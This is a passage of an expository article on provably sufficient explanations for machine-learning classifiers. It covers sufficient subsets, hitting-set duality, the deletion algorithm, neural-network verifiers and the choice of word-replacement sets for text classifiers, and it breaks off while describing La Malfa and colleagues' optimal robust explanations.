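# Provably sufficient explanations for language models

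## What is a provably sufficient explanation, and how is it computed for images?

A provably sufficient explanation of a machine-learning prediction is a part of the input that, if kept the same, guarantees the same prediction under every allowed change to the rest. A mathematical proof covers all such changes at once. Suppose a program labels the film review "a dull and overlong sequel" as negative. If a proof shows that keeping "dull" keeps the label negative, whatever words replace the other four, then "dull" is a sufficient explanation of the label.

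These explanations come from formal explainability, a branch of computer science that applies logic and automated reasoning to machine-learning models. The better-known alternatives rely on sampling. LIME and SHAP score each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by its estimated influence on the output, and Anchors looks for a set of features that keeps the prediction the same in most sampled variations. Marques-Silva (2022) objects in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that explanations without a proof can fit contradictory outcomes. For example, an explanation of a declined loan application may also hold for an approved one. A proof rules this out but takes a lot of computing time, so the method has mostly been limited to small classifiers of tables and images. Language models add difficulties, such as deciding what counts as a change to a word, but the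 definitions and basic algorithm stay the same and are easier to follow on simpler inputs.

### Sufficient subsets and their names

Take a classifier f and an input v with n features. A subset S of the features is a sufficient subset for the prediction f(v) if the following holds:

for every allowed input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

In the original definition, "allowed" means that the features outside S may take any value in their domain. Later work on images allows a narrower set of values. The whole input is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sufficient subsets. A sufficient subset is subset-minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient. It is a smallest sufficient subset if no other sufficient subset has fewer features.

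*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives an example that shows the difference between a subset-minimal and a smallest sufficient subset. A simple probabilistic model admits or rejects university applicants based on four yes/no features: work experience, first-time application, passed entrance exam and good grades. For an applicant with all four, work experience and good grades form a sufficient subset, because the model admits such an applicant even if they failed the exam and had applied before. The table of all 16 possible applicants shows that work experience, a first-time application and a passed exam are also sufficient together. None of these three can be dropped, so this subset is subset-minimal, but it is not a smallest one because the first subset has only two features.

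This kind of explanation has several names, partly because two research teams arrived at it independently, as Marques-Silva recounts. Shih and colleagues compiled classifiers into decision diagrams, which are branching charts of yes/no tests, and called their explanations prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations, a term from the theory of Boolean functions. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) explains that the feature values are an implicant because they imply the classification, and that the implicant is prime because no proper subset of those values does.

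Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, used abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. They treated the prediction as the observation and the feature values as the hypotheses. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that entails the prediction. The approach works for any model expressible as constraints for an automated solver, and they demonstrated it on neural networks.

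Darwiche, from the first of these teams, later introduced the name "sufficient reason" for PI-explanations in a paper with Hirth, *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). The paper also defines the complete reason behind a decision as all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". In one example, an applicant named Greg is admitted because he passed the entrance exam and either had applied before or had work experience. That complete reason contains two sufficient reasons, exam plus earlier application and exam plus work experience. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) treats sufficient reasons, PI-explanations and abductive explanations as the same thing.

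### A worked example

A simple example is a classifier with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 0 or 1. It outputs "yes" when 3a + 2b + 2c + d is at least 4. Here all four inputs are 1, so the total is 8 and the output is "yes".

All the weights are positive, so the most damaging change is to set every free input to 0. A subset is therefore sufficient exactly when its weights add up to at least 4. The weights of {a,b} and {a,c} add up to 5, and those of {a,d} and {b,c} add up to 4. The other two pairs, {b,d} and {c,d}, total only 3, and no single input has a weight of at least 4. Every set of three contains one of the four sufficient pairs, so the subset-minimal sufficient subsets are {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d} and {b,c}. Each has two members, so here each is also a smallest sufficient subset.

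A contrastive set is a minimal set of features whose change, with everything else held fixed, can alter the output. In the example, the change has to remove at least 5 from the total of 8. The contrastive sets are {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c,d}, because setting all the features in any one of them to 0 removes enough. Setting a and d to 0 removes only 4, so the output is still "yes".

The sufficient subsets and the contrastive sets determine each other, because each family consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set of a family contains at least one element of every set in the family, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it does the same. A minimal hitting set of the contrastive sets {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c,d} contains either a and one of b, c and d, or both b and c. These are the four sufficient subsets. A minimal hitting set of those four contains either a and one of b and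 c, or all of b, c and d, which gives the three contrastive sets.

Marques-Silva states the general result that the subset-minimal sufficient subsets are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. This result builds on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems. A sufficient subset must share an element with every contrastive set, because otherwise one could flip the output by changing a contrastive set while leaving the sufficient subset untouched. Conversely, a subset that shares an element with every contrastive set is sufficient, because the features outside it contain no contrastive set, so changing them cannot flip the output.

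This duality gives two notions about single features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some subset-minimal sufficient subset, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. In the example, all four inputs are relevant, even d with its weight of 1, and none is necessary. If the threshold is raised from 4 to 7, the only subset-minimal sufficient subset is {a,b,c}, so a, b and c are necessary and d is irrelevant. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that relevance could also be defined through contrastive sets, because a feature belongs to some subset-minimal sufficient subset if and only if it belongs to some contrastive set. A feature is necessary exactly when it forms a contrastive set by itself.

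Duality can also be used to find a smallest sufficient subset. The procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues keeps a list of feature sets, from each of which the explanation has to include at least one feature. It repeatedly picks a smallest set that meets this requirement and tests whether it is sufficient. In the example, the list starts empty, so the procedure first tests fixing nothing. This fails, for instance when a and b are 0, so {a,b} is added to the list. Fixing a alone fails when b, c and d are 0, which adds {b,c,d}. Fixing b alone fails when a and c are 0, which adds {a,c}. The smallest sets that include a feature from all three have two members. The first one tested, {a,b}, passes, and no smaller set could be sufficient. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this method is often more efficient than a direct search, although in the worst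 case the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features.

### The deletion algorithm

Most work on neural networks settles for a subset-minimal subset, which needs only one test per feature. The standard procedure runs as follows.

1. Hold every feature at its original value.
2. Take the next feature in some chosen order and free it, along with any features already free.
3. Query the verifier, a program that tries to prove that the prediction stays the same for all allowed values of the free features.
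4. If the proof succeeds, leave the feature free for good. If sufficiency fails, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
5. Stop when every feature has had its turn.

On the four-input classifier, two different orders lead to two different explanations:

| Order | Feature tested | Still held | Sum of held weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a | b, c, d | 5 | free a |
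| | b | c, d | 3 | keep b |
| | c | b, d | 3 | keep c |
| | d | b, c | 4 | free d |
| d, c, b, a | d | a, b, c | 7 | free d |
| | c | a, b | 5 | free c |
| | b | a | 3 | keep b |
| | a | b | 2 | keep a |

The first order gives {b,c} and the second gives {a,b}, and both answers are correct. Input a has the largest weight, but the first subset omits it because the other three inputs were sufficient without it when it was tested for removal. A feature missing from one sufficient subset may well affect the model's output.

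A single pass is enough because fixing more features can never break sufficiency. When the algorithm tests a feature early, many others are still fixed. If the guarantee fails then, it will also fail later, when fewer features are fixed.

Features that pass when tested separately may not be safe to free together, because two features can each be irrelevant alone and decisive together, as *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) notes. In the example, any one of the four inputs can change without flipping the output, but changing both a and b brings the total down to 3, which flips it. The basic algorithm therefore tests features sequentially, which makes it slow on images. A handwritten digit from MNIST, the standard test collection, has 784 pixels and so needs 784 queries, each of which may be hard. The order of the tests also affects the size of the explanation, but *FAME* notes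 that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

### What a verifier does

A verifier checks a network's predictions over a whole set of images, usually an infinite one. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes three possible results: a proof that the prediction is the same across the set, a counterfactual (an input in the set that gets a different prediction), or nothing conclusive.

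The simplest kind of proof passes ranges through the network in place of numbers. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate it on a toy network with three inputs. When the inputs are 0, 1 and 1, the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. They fix the second and third inputs and let the first vary between 0 and 1. The first hidden neuron then ranges from 3 to 5, and the output scores range from 15 to 22 for class 1 and from 46 to 55 for class 2. Because the output ranges do not overlap, class 2 scores higher for every value of the free input, so the two fixed inputs form a sufficient subset.

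In larger networks, these ranges tend to widen with each layer until they overlap, even when the true outputs never would. Verifiers therefore use tighter relaxations, which are simplified bounds that still contain every value the network can produce. If these also fail, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. The verifier picks a unit whose input could be positive or negative and computes new bounds for each case, while also searching for a counterfactual. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so practical tools stop at a time limit.

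A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. With a time limit, a complete verifier becomes incomplete in practice. Soundness guarantees that an explanation is sufficient, because the features the verifier has freed can vary within the allowed range without changing the prediction. Without completeness, the explanation may not be minimal, because the deletion algorithm keeps a feature when the verifier times out, just as it does when the verifier finds a counterfactual. A large explanation may therefore reflect either a hard decision by the network or a verifier that ran out of time, and the two can't be distinguished by size alone.

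Image queries also limit how far the free pixels may change, usually to within a small amount ε of their original values. Bassan and colleagues call this version more feasible than the original one, in which free features can take any value. Wide ranges give loose bounds and leave the signs of many units uncertain. They also allow images that are mostly noise or show another object, and it would be strange to require the same prediction for those. However, the restriction weakens what the proof establishes. If a set of pixels is proved sufficient for ε = 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, keeping those pixels fixed guarantees the same prediction under slight changes of shade elsewhere in the image, but the prediction may change if someone paints over the background. If the network is already stable under all changes of that size, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation contains no pixels,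 so Boumazouza and colleagues average only over images for which this is not the case. Explanation sizes from experiments with different ε are not comparable.

### Where image explanations stand

The reference methods are VeriX (2023) and VeriX+ (2024). VeriX essentially runs the deletion algorithm one pixel at a time. VeriX+ first sorts the pixels by how little each seems to disturb the predicted class, then tries to free them in batches, halving a batch when the proof fails. Subset-minimality can still be proved only for very small networks. De Palma and colleagues put the limit for earlier methods at 20 to 60 ReLU units. For larger networks, the explanations are sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

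Bassan and colleagues speed up the queries by shrinking the network. Their method merges neurons that behave alike and tracks the resulting error, so that the reduced network outputs ranges that enclose the original outputs. Any subset that is sufficient for the reduced network is then sufficient for the original. If a proof fails, the method runs the counterfactual through the original network. If the counterfactual changes that network's prediction too, the pixel stays in the explanation. Otherwise the reduction was too coarse, so the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This cut computing time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 56% on GTSRB (traffic signs). With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the average explanation shrank from 409 to 204 pixels.

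In the same experiments, across 100 images per collection, the subsets that Anchors found by sampling were truly sufficient in 25% of cases on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. For SIS, another heuristic method, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%. But Anchors took about half a second per MNIST image, while the proved explanation took two minutes.

FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids the sequential bottleneck. Its relaxation bounds how far any rival class can gain on the predicted one. Each pixel has its own worst-case contribution to this bound, and the contributions add up. FAME can therefore free many pixels in one step, without fixing an order in advance, as long as their contributions sum to no more than the predicted class's lead. It then recomputes the bounds under tighter limits on what may still vary, which often frees more pixels. On a convolutional network for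 traffic signs, FAME produced explanations averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, against 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+.

An explanation without a proof of minimality can be smaller than one with it, as it was here, because subset-minimal subsets of the same image can differ in size, and VeriX+ finds only the one that results from the order in which it checks pixels. On a simpler traffic-sign network, FAME was about ten times faster than VeriX+, but its explanations were larger, at 333 pixels against 313. Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a residual network on CIFAR-10, a deeper design for which they know of no earlier formal explanations.

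In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) object that VeriX guards against every other class at once, so the most easily confused class shapes the explanation, whether or not that confusion matters. A stop sign may be most easily confused with "no passing", but mistaking it for "60 kph" is the dangerous error. Their system, ViTaX, lets the user choose a class, ranks the pixels by how strongly they influence the model towards it, and proves that changing the top-ranked pixels by up to ε cannot make the model predict that class. This answers a practical safety question, but the top-ranked pixels are not a sufficient subset, because the proof varies them and holds all the others fixed, the reverse of what sufficiency requires.

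De Palma and colleagues experiment on the largest networks in this line of work. Their algorithm, FaVeX, reuses the case splits of earlier queries and starts each search for a counterfactual from the most promising point of the previous one. On small networks this made it up to 16 times faster than earlier procedures. For larger networks they also change the definition of an explanation, sorting pixels into three groups: invariant pixels, which the verifier has proved free; counterfactual pixels, for which it found an input that changes the prediction; and unknown pixels, on which it ran out of time. The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown pixels. Unknown pixels stay free during later queries, whereas the standard procedure fixes them, so the region to search is larger and counterfactuals are easier to find.

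They compared both kinds of explanation, computed with the same algorithm and a limit of 60 seconds per query. The figures are averages per image:

| Network | Images | Kind | Pixels in explanation | Of these, with a counterfactual | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 25,000 activations | 10 from MNIST | standard | 248 | 0 | 2,690 |
| | | three-way split | 255 | 160 | 613 |
| | 10 from CIFAR-10 | standard | 461 | 0 | 8,984 |
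| | | three-way split | 462 | 210 | 1,151 |
| about 230,000 activations | 3 from MNIST | standard | 452 | 0 | 14,318 |
| | | three-way split | 457 | 207 | 4,447 |
| | 3 from CIFAR-10 | standard | 731 | 0 | 25,487 |
| | | three-way split | 733 | 467 | 6,533 |

On the larger network, a standard explanation of one MNIST digit took about four hours to compute. Each pixel in it was included because a query had timed out, not because the verifier had shown that the pixel mattered. The new kind took about 74 minutes and marked 207 pixels with an actual counterfactual. But it contained 457 of the 784 pixels, so as a sufficient subset it was hardly more readable than the standard explanation. The test also covered only three images. De Palma and colleagues base their case on the counterfactual pixels, which in their illustrations show a recognisable change of one digit into another.

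The counterfactual found for a counterfactual pixel may also change unknown pixels, which the finished explanation holds fixed, so it does not prove that the pixel is necessary to the explanation. The proof shows only that the counterfactual and unknown pixels together are sufficient.

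## Which replacements for the omitted words should count?

In the image experiments, each free pixel could vary within a small range around its original value. Text has no obvious equivalent to making a pixel slightly lighter, which leaves an image almost the same. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so a word such as "dull" can be replaced with other tokens but not shifted slightly. Texts also vary in length, whereas an image classifier takes images of one fixed size.

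A single word can also reverse the meaning of the rest of the sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied how to prove that a text classifier gives the same label to reworded versions of a sentence. When they generated rewordings of medical questions, they did not use negation, because it turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

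To prove that some words are sufficient, we must first choose a replacement set, meaning the values that each omitted word may take. If a subset of the words is sufficient under one replacement set, it is also sufficient under any smaller set contained in that one, because the proof already covers those texts. As the replacement set grows, the smallest sufficient subset therefore stays the same size or gets larger.

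### Any word, a mask or nothing

When applied to text, the original definition lets each omitted word become any item in the vocabulary. For example, a model might label the review "a dull and overlong sequel" negative. If only "dull" is held in place, the other four words can change to give "never dull and always gripping". A model that handles negation should label this positive, so "dull" is not sufficient. Holding "overlong" as well does not help, because the review can still become "neither dull nor overlong, thankfully". A proof over the whole vocabulary would cover every text of the same length with the held words in the same places. The better a model handles context, the less likely it is that such a proof exists for a few words.

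The number of texts is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, four free positions allow about 8 × 10¹⁷ texts. Verifiers therefore enclose all the texts in a simple shape rather than check each one. The shape is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each number in the embeddings. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that a box cannot express a limit on how many words change. If only one word of a sentence may change, at any position and to any word, the smallest box around the resulting sentences contains every sentence of that length.

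At the other extreme, each omitted word has a single replacement. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares several ways of removing words, including deleting them, setting their embeddings to zero and replacing them with a special mask token. It measures how far the model's confidence in its original label drops when only the selected words remain. Each check needs one run of the model and no verifier, but the result covers only one altered text.

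Testing only the fully masked text also breaks a property the deletion algorithm relies on, that holding more features never destroys sufficiency. Take the positive review "not only good but moving". A model will probably still predict positive when only "good" is visible, but it may well predict negative when "not" is visible too. A stricter version lets each omitted word be either itself or the mask, in every combination. Holding "good" then requires checking 16 texts, including the one that shows only "not" and "good", which restores the property. For short texts, a computer can check every combination. Deleting words instead of masking them has the further problem that the remaining words close up and may form a new phrase. Without "only", the review becomes "not good but moving".

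### Balls and boxes around an embedding

Since a network turns each word into a vector of numbers, a verifier can treat those numbers much like pixels. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, who produced the first provable explanations of text classifiers, define two replacement sets of this kind. For a word w with embedding x_w, they are:

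- the ball, which contains every vector x with ‖x − x_w‖ ≤ ε;
- the box, which is the smallest box around the embeddings of the k words closest to w.

The held words keep their embeddings, and each of the others may take any value in its own ball or box.

A toy example with two-number embeddings shows how these sets relate to actual words. Suppose "dull" is at (1.0, 2.0), "slow" at (0.6, 2.2) and "boring" at (1.3, 2.4). The distance from "dull" is about 0.45 to "slow" and 0.5 to "boring", so a ball of radius 0.3 around "dull" contains infinitely many vectors but no other word. A proof that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball therefore doesn't cover any replacement that a writer could make.

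The smallest box around all three words runs from 0.6 to 1.3 in the first number and from 2.0 to 2.4 in the second. A proof over this box covers "slow" and "boring", but also any other word inside it, such as one at the corner (0.6, 2.4), even though that word is further from "dull" than "slow" and "boring" are. Most points in the box are not words. If the prediction changes only at (1.3, 2.0), where there is no word, the proof fails and "dull" stays in the explanation, although no word in the box would change the label. The explanation is still sufficient for the words in the box, but it may be longer than necessary.

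Checking only the real words would avoid this, and it is possible for short texts. If each of four omitted words can stay as it is or become one of 15 others, there are 65,536 texts to check. With 20 omitted words there are about 10²⁴, so a box becomes the practical choice.

Casadio and colleagues measured what they call the embedding gap, the mismatch between regions of embedding space and real text. They used a small network on two tasks, recognising when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot and recognising medical questions. A separate language model turned each sentence into a single point given by 30 numbers. They drew a region around each training sentence of the relevant class and used a verifier to check whether the label stayed the same throughout. They then generated thousands of altered sentences using typos, word-level changes and, for the medical questions, paraphrases.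 Finally, they counted how many of these fell inside any of the regions.

| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| cube, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| box around altered versions of the sentence | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
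| one large box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

The smallest cubes were easy to verify but contained almost no text, with only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences for the medical questions. Cubes ten times as wide contained far more text, but the verifier could verify hardly any of them. Boxes built from altered versions of each sentence did better on both counts. On the robot questions, these boxes had about the same average volume as the wider cubes, so the improvement came from their shape and position.

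A complete verifier raised the proved share for these boxes to 11.7% on the robot questions and 61.6% on the medical ones, compared with 1.8% and 38.0% for the wider cubes. The first verifier's loose bounds therefore caused much of the cubes' poor result on the medical questions. The counts of altered sentences also favour the boxes somewhat, because the same kinds of alteration produced both the boxes and the test sentences. The percentages do not apply directly to explanations, because these regions surround whole sentences and an explanation needs a separate region for each omitted word. The experiment still shows that a high rate of successful proofs is possible when the regions cover almost no real text.

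### Synonym lists

In research on certified robustness, synonym lists often come from embeddings, so using a list may not avoid the embedding gap, even though it names the allowed words. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) defines a word's synonyms as its k nearest neighbours within a set distance in embedding space, and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) still uses this definition. The allowed texts are all those in which each word is either the original or one of its listed synonyms.

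Words that are close in embedding space don't always have similar meanings. Embeddings learned from context often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, because both words appear in similar sentences. La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on the sentiment task itself, which draws together words associated with the same label. Replacing a word with a neighbour is then less likely to change the sentiment, but the two may have little else in common. For example, "dull" and "badly acted" criticise a film for different reasons.

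Whether a substitution is harmless depends on the task as well as on the two words, even when they are near-synonyms. Casadio and colleagues cite a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Changing "good" to "best" can change the correct label there, though it would hardly matter in a film review.

Human judgements give little support for assuming that automatic rewording always preserves a sentence's label. Casadio and colleagues had two annotators rate 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For typos and simple word-level changes, such as dropping a word or changing a tense, the annotators judged that the original label still applied in 85% to 98% of cases, depending on the annotator and dataset. For rephrasings by Vicuna, a chatbot, the range was 70% to 88%. The annotators often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label, with an agreement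 score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect. The study did not test single-word synonym swaps, which Casadio and colleagues left to the chatbot's rephrasings, so its results are only indirect evidence about synonym lists.

A bad synonym changes what the result means, although it does not make a proof false. If a list for "dull" includes "quiet", a good model might correctly change its label after the swap. The proof then fails, and "dull" enters the explanation because of a mistake in the list. If the proof succeeds, the model's label has stayed the same despite a difference in meaning that perhaps should have changed it.

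Bouri and colleagues also object that many certified defences assume access to an attacker's synonym list, which is often unrealistic. An explanation involves no attacker, so whoever asks for one can specify the list. The proof then covers only replacements on that list, so readers need to know what is on it to understand what the proof guarantees.

### Insertions, deletions and paraphrases

All the sets so far except deletion keep the number of words the same. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, allows the length to change. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Boxes cannot represent changes in length because they need a fixed number of positions.

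Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead calculate how much one edit can change a classifier's scores. If the predicted class scores 5 points above the next class, and one edit can reduce that gap by at most 2, then two edits cannot change the label. They applied the method to convolutional networks, a simpler design than the transformers behind current language models. On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, they proved that the classifier stayed correct under any single edit for 38.8% of texts, and under any two edits for 13.9%.

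Texts that are a small edit distance apart can have different meanings. Changing one character turns "dull" into "full", and "now" into "not". Insertions also undermine the definition of a sufficient subset. If new words may appear anywhere, one has to decide what holding a word in place means, for example that the held words must all appear in their original order. The full input is usually guaranteed to be sufficient, but under that definition even the whole review is not sufficient if words may be inserted freely, since someone could put "nobody could call this" in front of "a dull and overlong sequel". Limiting insertions, or banning them near the held words, would restore some guarantees, but each such rule is another choice that affects the explanation.

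Paraphrases come closest to the everyday idea of saying the same thing differently, but they are the hardest replacements to define formally. No complete list of them exists, and a paraphrase may drop words that the explanation is supposed to hold fixed. Casadio and colleagues generate example paraphrases and draw a box around their sentence embeddings. These examples can be poor, as when Vicuna rephrased "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" and turned a question about a missed period into "I seem to have misplaced my period." Bouri and colleagues also note that paraphrasing attacks often alter the meaning.

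A box of this kind may also contain a sentence from the other class, in which case the verifier proves that the network mislabels that sentence. Casadio and colleagues found such sentences in 3 of 3,400 boxes for the worst of their models, and in none for the medical questions. These counts depend on the sentences they generated, so they don't rule out other such sentences.

### The whole text or nothing

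Large and small replacement sets cause opposite problems. With large sets, explanations tend to grow until they contain the whole text, which doesn't help a reader find the words that mattered. La Malfa and colleagues expect this in most cases if omitted words can take any value in embedding space. It can also happen with a bounded set. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest sufficient subset was already the whole text when the embeddings of omitted words could move within a ball of radius ε = 0.1. So moving the embedding of any one of the ten words within that ball, even "of", could change the prediction.

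With replacements that strictly preserve meaning, by contrast, the empty set can be sufficient, as it was for images on which the network was already stable. For example, a good synonym list can turn "a dull and overlong sequel" into "a boring and lengthy follow-up", and a robust model labels every version negative, so no word has to be kept to guarantee that label.

Certified robustness results show how common empty explanations could be. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% certified accuracy on the Yahoo benchmark, meaning that for about nine texts in ten the classifier provably kept the correct label under all the synonym substitutions they allowed. For each of those texts, the smallest sufficient subset under that synonym list is empty. Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% on IMDB film reviews. These small classifiers were trained to resist substitutions, and an ordinary model would have fewer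 empty explanations. But making a model more robust also makes this kind of explanation less informative.

Two robust models might both label the review negative, one because it responds to words that mean "dull" and the other because it is biased against sequels. Replacing "sequel" with "follow-up" does not expose the bias, because both words trigger it, so the two models get the same empty explanation. A third model might change its label when "lengthy" replaces "overlong". Its explanation will contain "overlong" because the proof has found a weakness in how the model handles wording. The model may rely just as much on "dull" but treat all its synonyms alike.

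To find out which content mattered, the replacement set has to include words that change the content. Swapping "dull" for "brilliant", or "sequel" for "debut", would distinguish the first two models. But the set can't allow every possible context, or the explanation will grow to cover the whole text again. As k, the number of nearest words allowed, increases, the explanation grows from nothing towards the full text. There is no rule for choosing where to stop, because that depends on what the reader wants to know.

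### Texts unlike the training data

A natural limit would be to exclude nonsense. Most combinations of vocabulary items are strings like "harbour dull seven overlong the", which no reviewer would write and which are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Masked texts can be equally unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues argue that explanations based on such inputs are misleading because people expect an explanation to reflect how the model learned to treat words as evidence. On inputs unlike its training data, however, the model's output depends heavily on things it did not learn from data, such as its random starting weights and the settings its designers chose.

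They give the example of a model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with a mask token and compares the outputs. But the mask never appeared in the training data for this task, so the model never learned what to predict for it, and the comparison depends on an essentially arbitrary output.

Strange inputs are a more serious problem for proofs than for averages. One strange input has little effect on an average over thousands of samples, but a proof of sufficiency fails if even one allowed text changes the label. A word may therefore stay in the explanation only because the model behaves erratically on a string nobody would write.

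The proof is still correct. Hase and colleagues accept that when replacing words changes a single trained model's output, the replacement undoubtedly caused the change. A guarantee that covers odd inputs is also useful if someone might submit them deliberately. The objection applies when a reader takes the explanation as an account of what the model learned.

One approach is to train the model on altered inputs as well. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training example, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This training lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. It worked better than choosing a less disruptive way to remove words. They do not claim that it removes all influence of the starting weights.

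This reply suits masks and deletions, where the altered texts follow a simple pattern that a model can learn. It is weaker when any word can be a replacement, because random training examples can cover only a tiny share of the possible texts. It also requires retraining, so the explanation describes the new model and cannot explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

### Limiting the test to likely text

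The other reply is to leave the model unchanged and count only realistic texts. This needs a formal rule for what is realistic, such as a second model that accepts or rejects each text. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies the computational hardness of explanations restricted in this way. The verifier must search for a text that both changes the prediction and passes the second model's test. If the second model is a neural network, this search can be hard even when the classifier is simple. And if the second model wrongly rejects "never dull and always gripping", the verifier may declare "dull" sufficient because the search excluded that counterexample.

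Even a perfect filter would not stop explanations from growing to the whole text. It would exclude meaningless strings, on which the model behaves erratically, but fluent sentences can still negate or contradict the held words. For example, any sensible filter should accept "Never dull and always gripping", which negates "dull".

Restricting the allowed inputs can also produce misleading explanations, because words in realistic text depend on one another. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) analyses this problem for classifiers with a finite set of features. In one example, the classifier has two yes/no features but uses only the first, and a constraint requires the second to be 1 whenever the first is 1. For an input where both are 0, holding the second at 0 forces the first to be 0 as well, which fixes the prediction. The second feature is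 then a sufficient subset by itself, although the classifier never uses it.

The same could happen with a fixed phrase. Suppose a classifier looks only at the last word of a review, and "the lord of the" is followed by "rings" in every text the filter accepts. If a review ends with "the lord of the rings", holding the first four words of that phrase in their original positions guarantees the prediction. The proof is valid, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used those four words.

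There can be very many such explanations. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier uses only the last feature. With 21 features, a constraint sets that feature to 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are 1. If all the features are 1, any ten of the first 20 are sufficient, so there are 184,756 subset-minimal explanations that do not mention the only feature the classifier uses.

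Cooper and Amgoud solve this by discarding an explanation if another applies to all the same allowed inputs and more. In the two-feature example, three inputs are allowed. The explanation that holds the first feature at 0 applies to two of them, and the one that holds the second at 0 applies to only one of those two, so only the first explanation remains. This removes the misleading explanation but makes the search considerably harder, because it requires comparing explanations as well as proving each one sufficient.

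They show that working from a sample of allowed inputs, such as a dataset, greatly reduces the computation needed, but the explanations are no longer guaranteed to be coherent with one another across different inputs. For text, a subset of words may also count as sufficient simply because the sample contains nothing that could contradict it, since few collections contain many reviews that share the same words in the same positions and differ elsewhere.

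## What did the first provable explanations of text classifiers show?

La Malfa and colleagues built the first method to prove that the words chosen to explain a text classifier's output are sufficient, and that no other sufficient set scores better on a given measure, such as length. They tried it on small networks that label film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. Many of the explanations were short and sensible, but the proofs could take hours even for networks with fewer than 20,000 parameters.

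### Optimal robust explanations

The method starts from a cost function C, which gives every word a positive cost. An optimal robust explanation (ORE) of a text is a set of words E that solves the following problem:

minimise the sum of C(w) over all words w in E, subject to E being a sufficient subset.

The words outside E may vary within the embedding balls or boxes described earlier. If all words have the same cost, an ORE is a smallest sufficient subset. Unequal costs let the user favour some words over others, for example by giving "the" and "of" high costs so that they appear only when needed for the proof. In the four-input classifier used earlier, which outputs "yes" when 3a + 2b + 2c + d is at least 4, the smallest sufficient subsets are {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d} and {b,c}. If a has a cost of 3 and the others have a cost of 1, only {b,c} is optimal. An ORE is always subset-minimal, because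 dropping an unneeded word would lower the total cost.

An abductive explanation in the original sense has to hold however the omitted features change, whereas an ORE has to hold only inside the balls or boxes. La Malfa and colleagues express this by adding one condition to the logical formula. Let N be the network written as constraints, ŷ its prediction, and B the statement that every word stays within its ball or box. An abductive explanation has to imply "if N, then ŷ", but an ORE only has to imply "if B and N, then ŷ". Because an ORE is an abductive explanation of this slightly different formula, existing search algorithms for abductive explanations also work for OREs.

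### Building up from counterexamples

The first of their two algorithms adapts the hitting-set procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues to word costs. At each step it proposes the lowest-cost set that includes at least one word changed in each counterexample found so far. The first proposed set that the verifier proves sufficient is optimal, because any lower-cost set allows a known counterexample.

On text, this procedure often failed to converge, especially with large balls or boxes. One reason is that a counterexample may change many words at once. If it changes 40 words of a 50-word review, it shows only that at least one of those 40 belongs in the explanation. A counterexample that changes two words is more useful because it leaves only two candidates.

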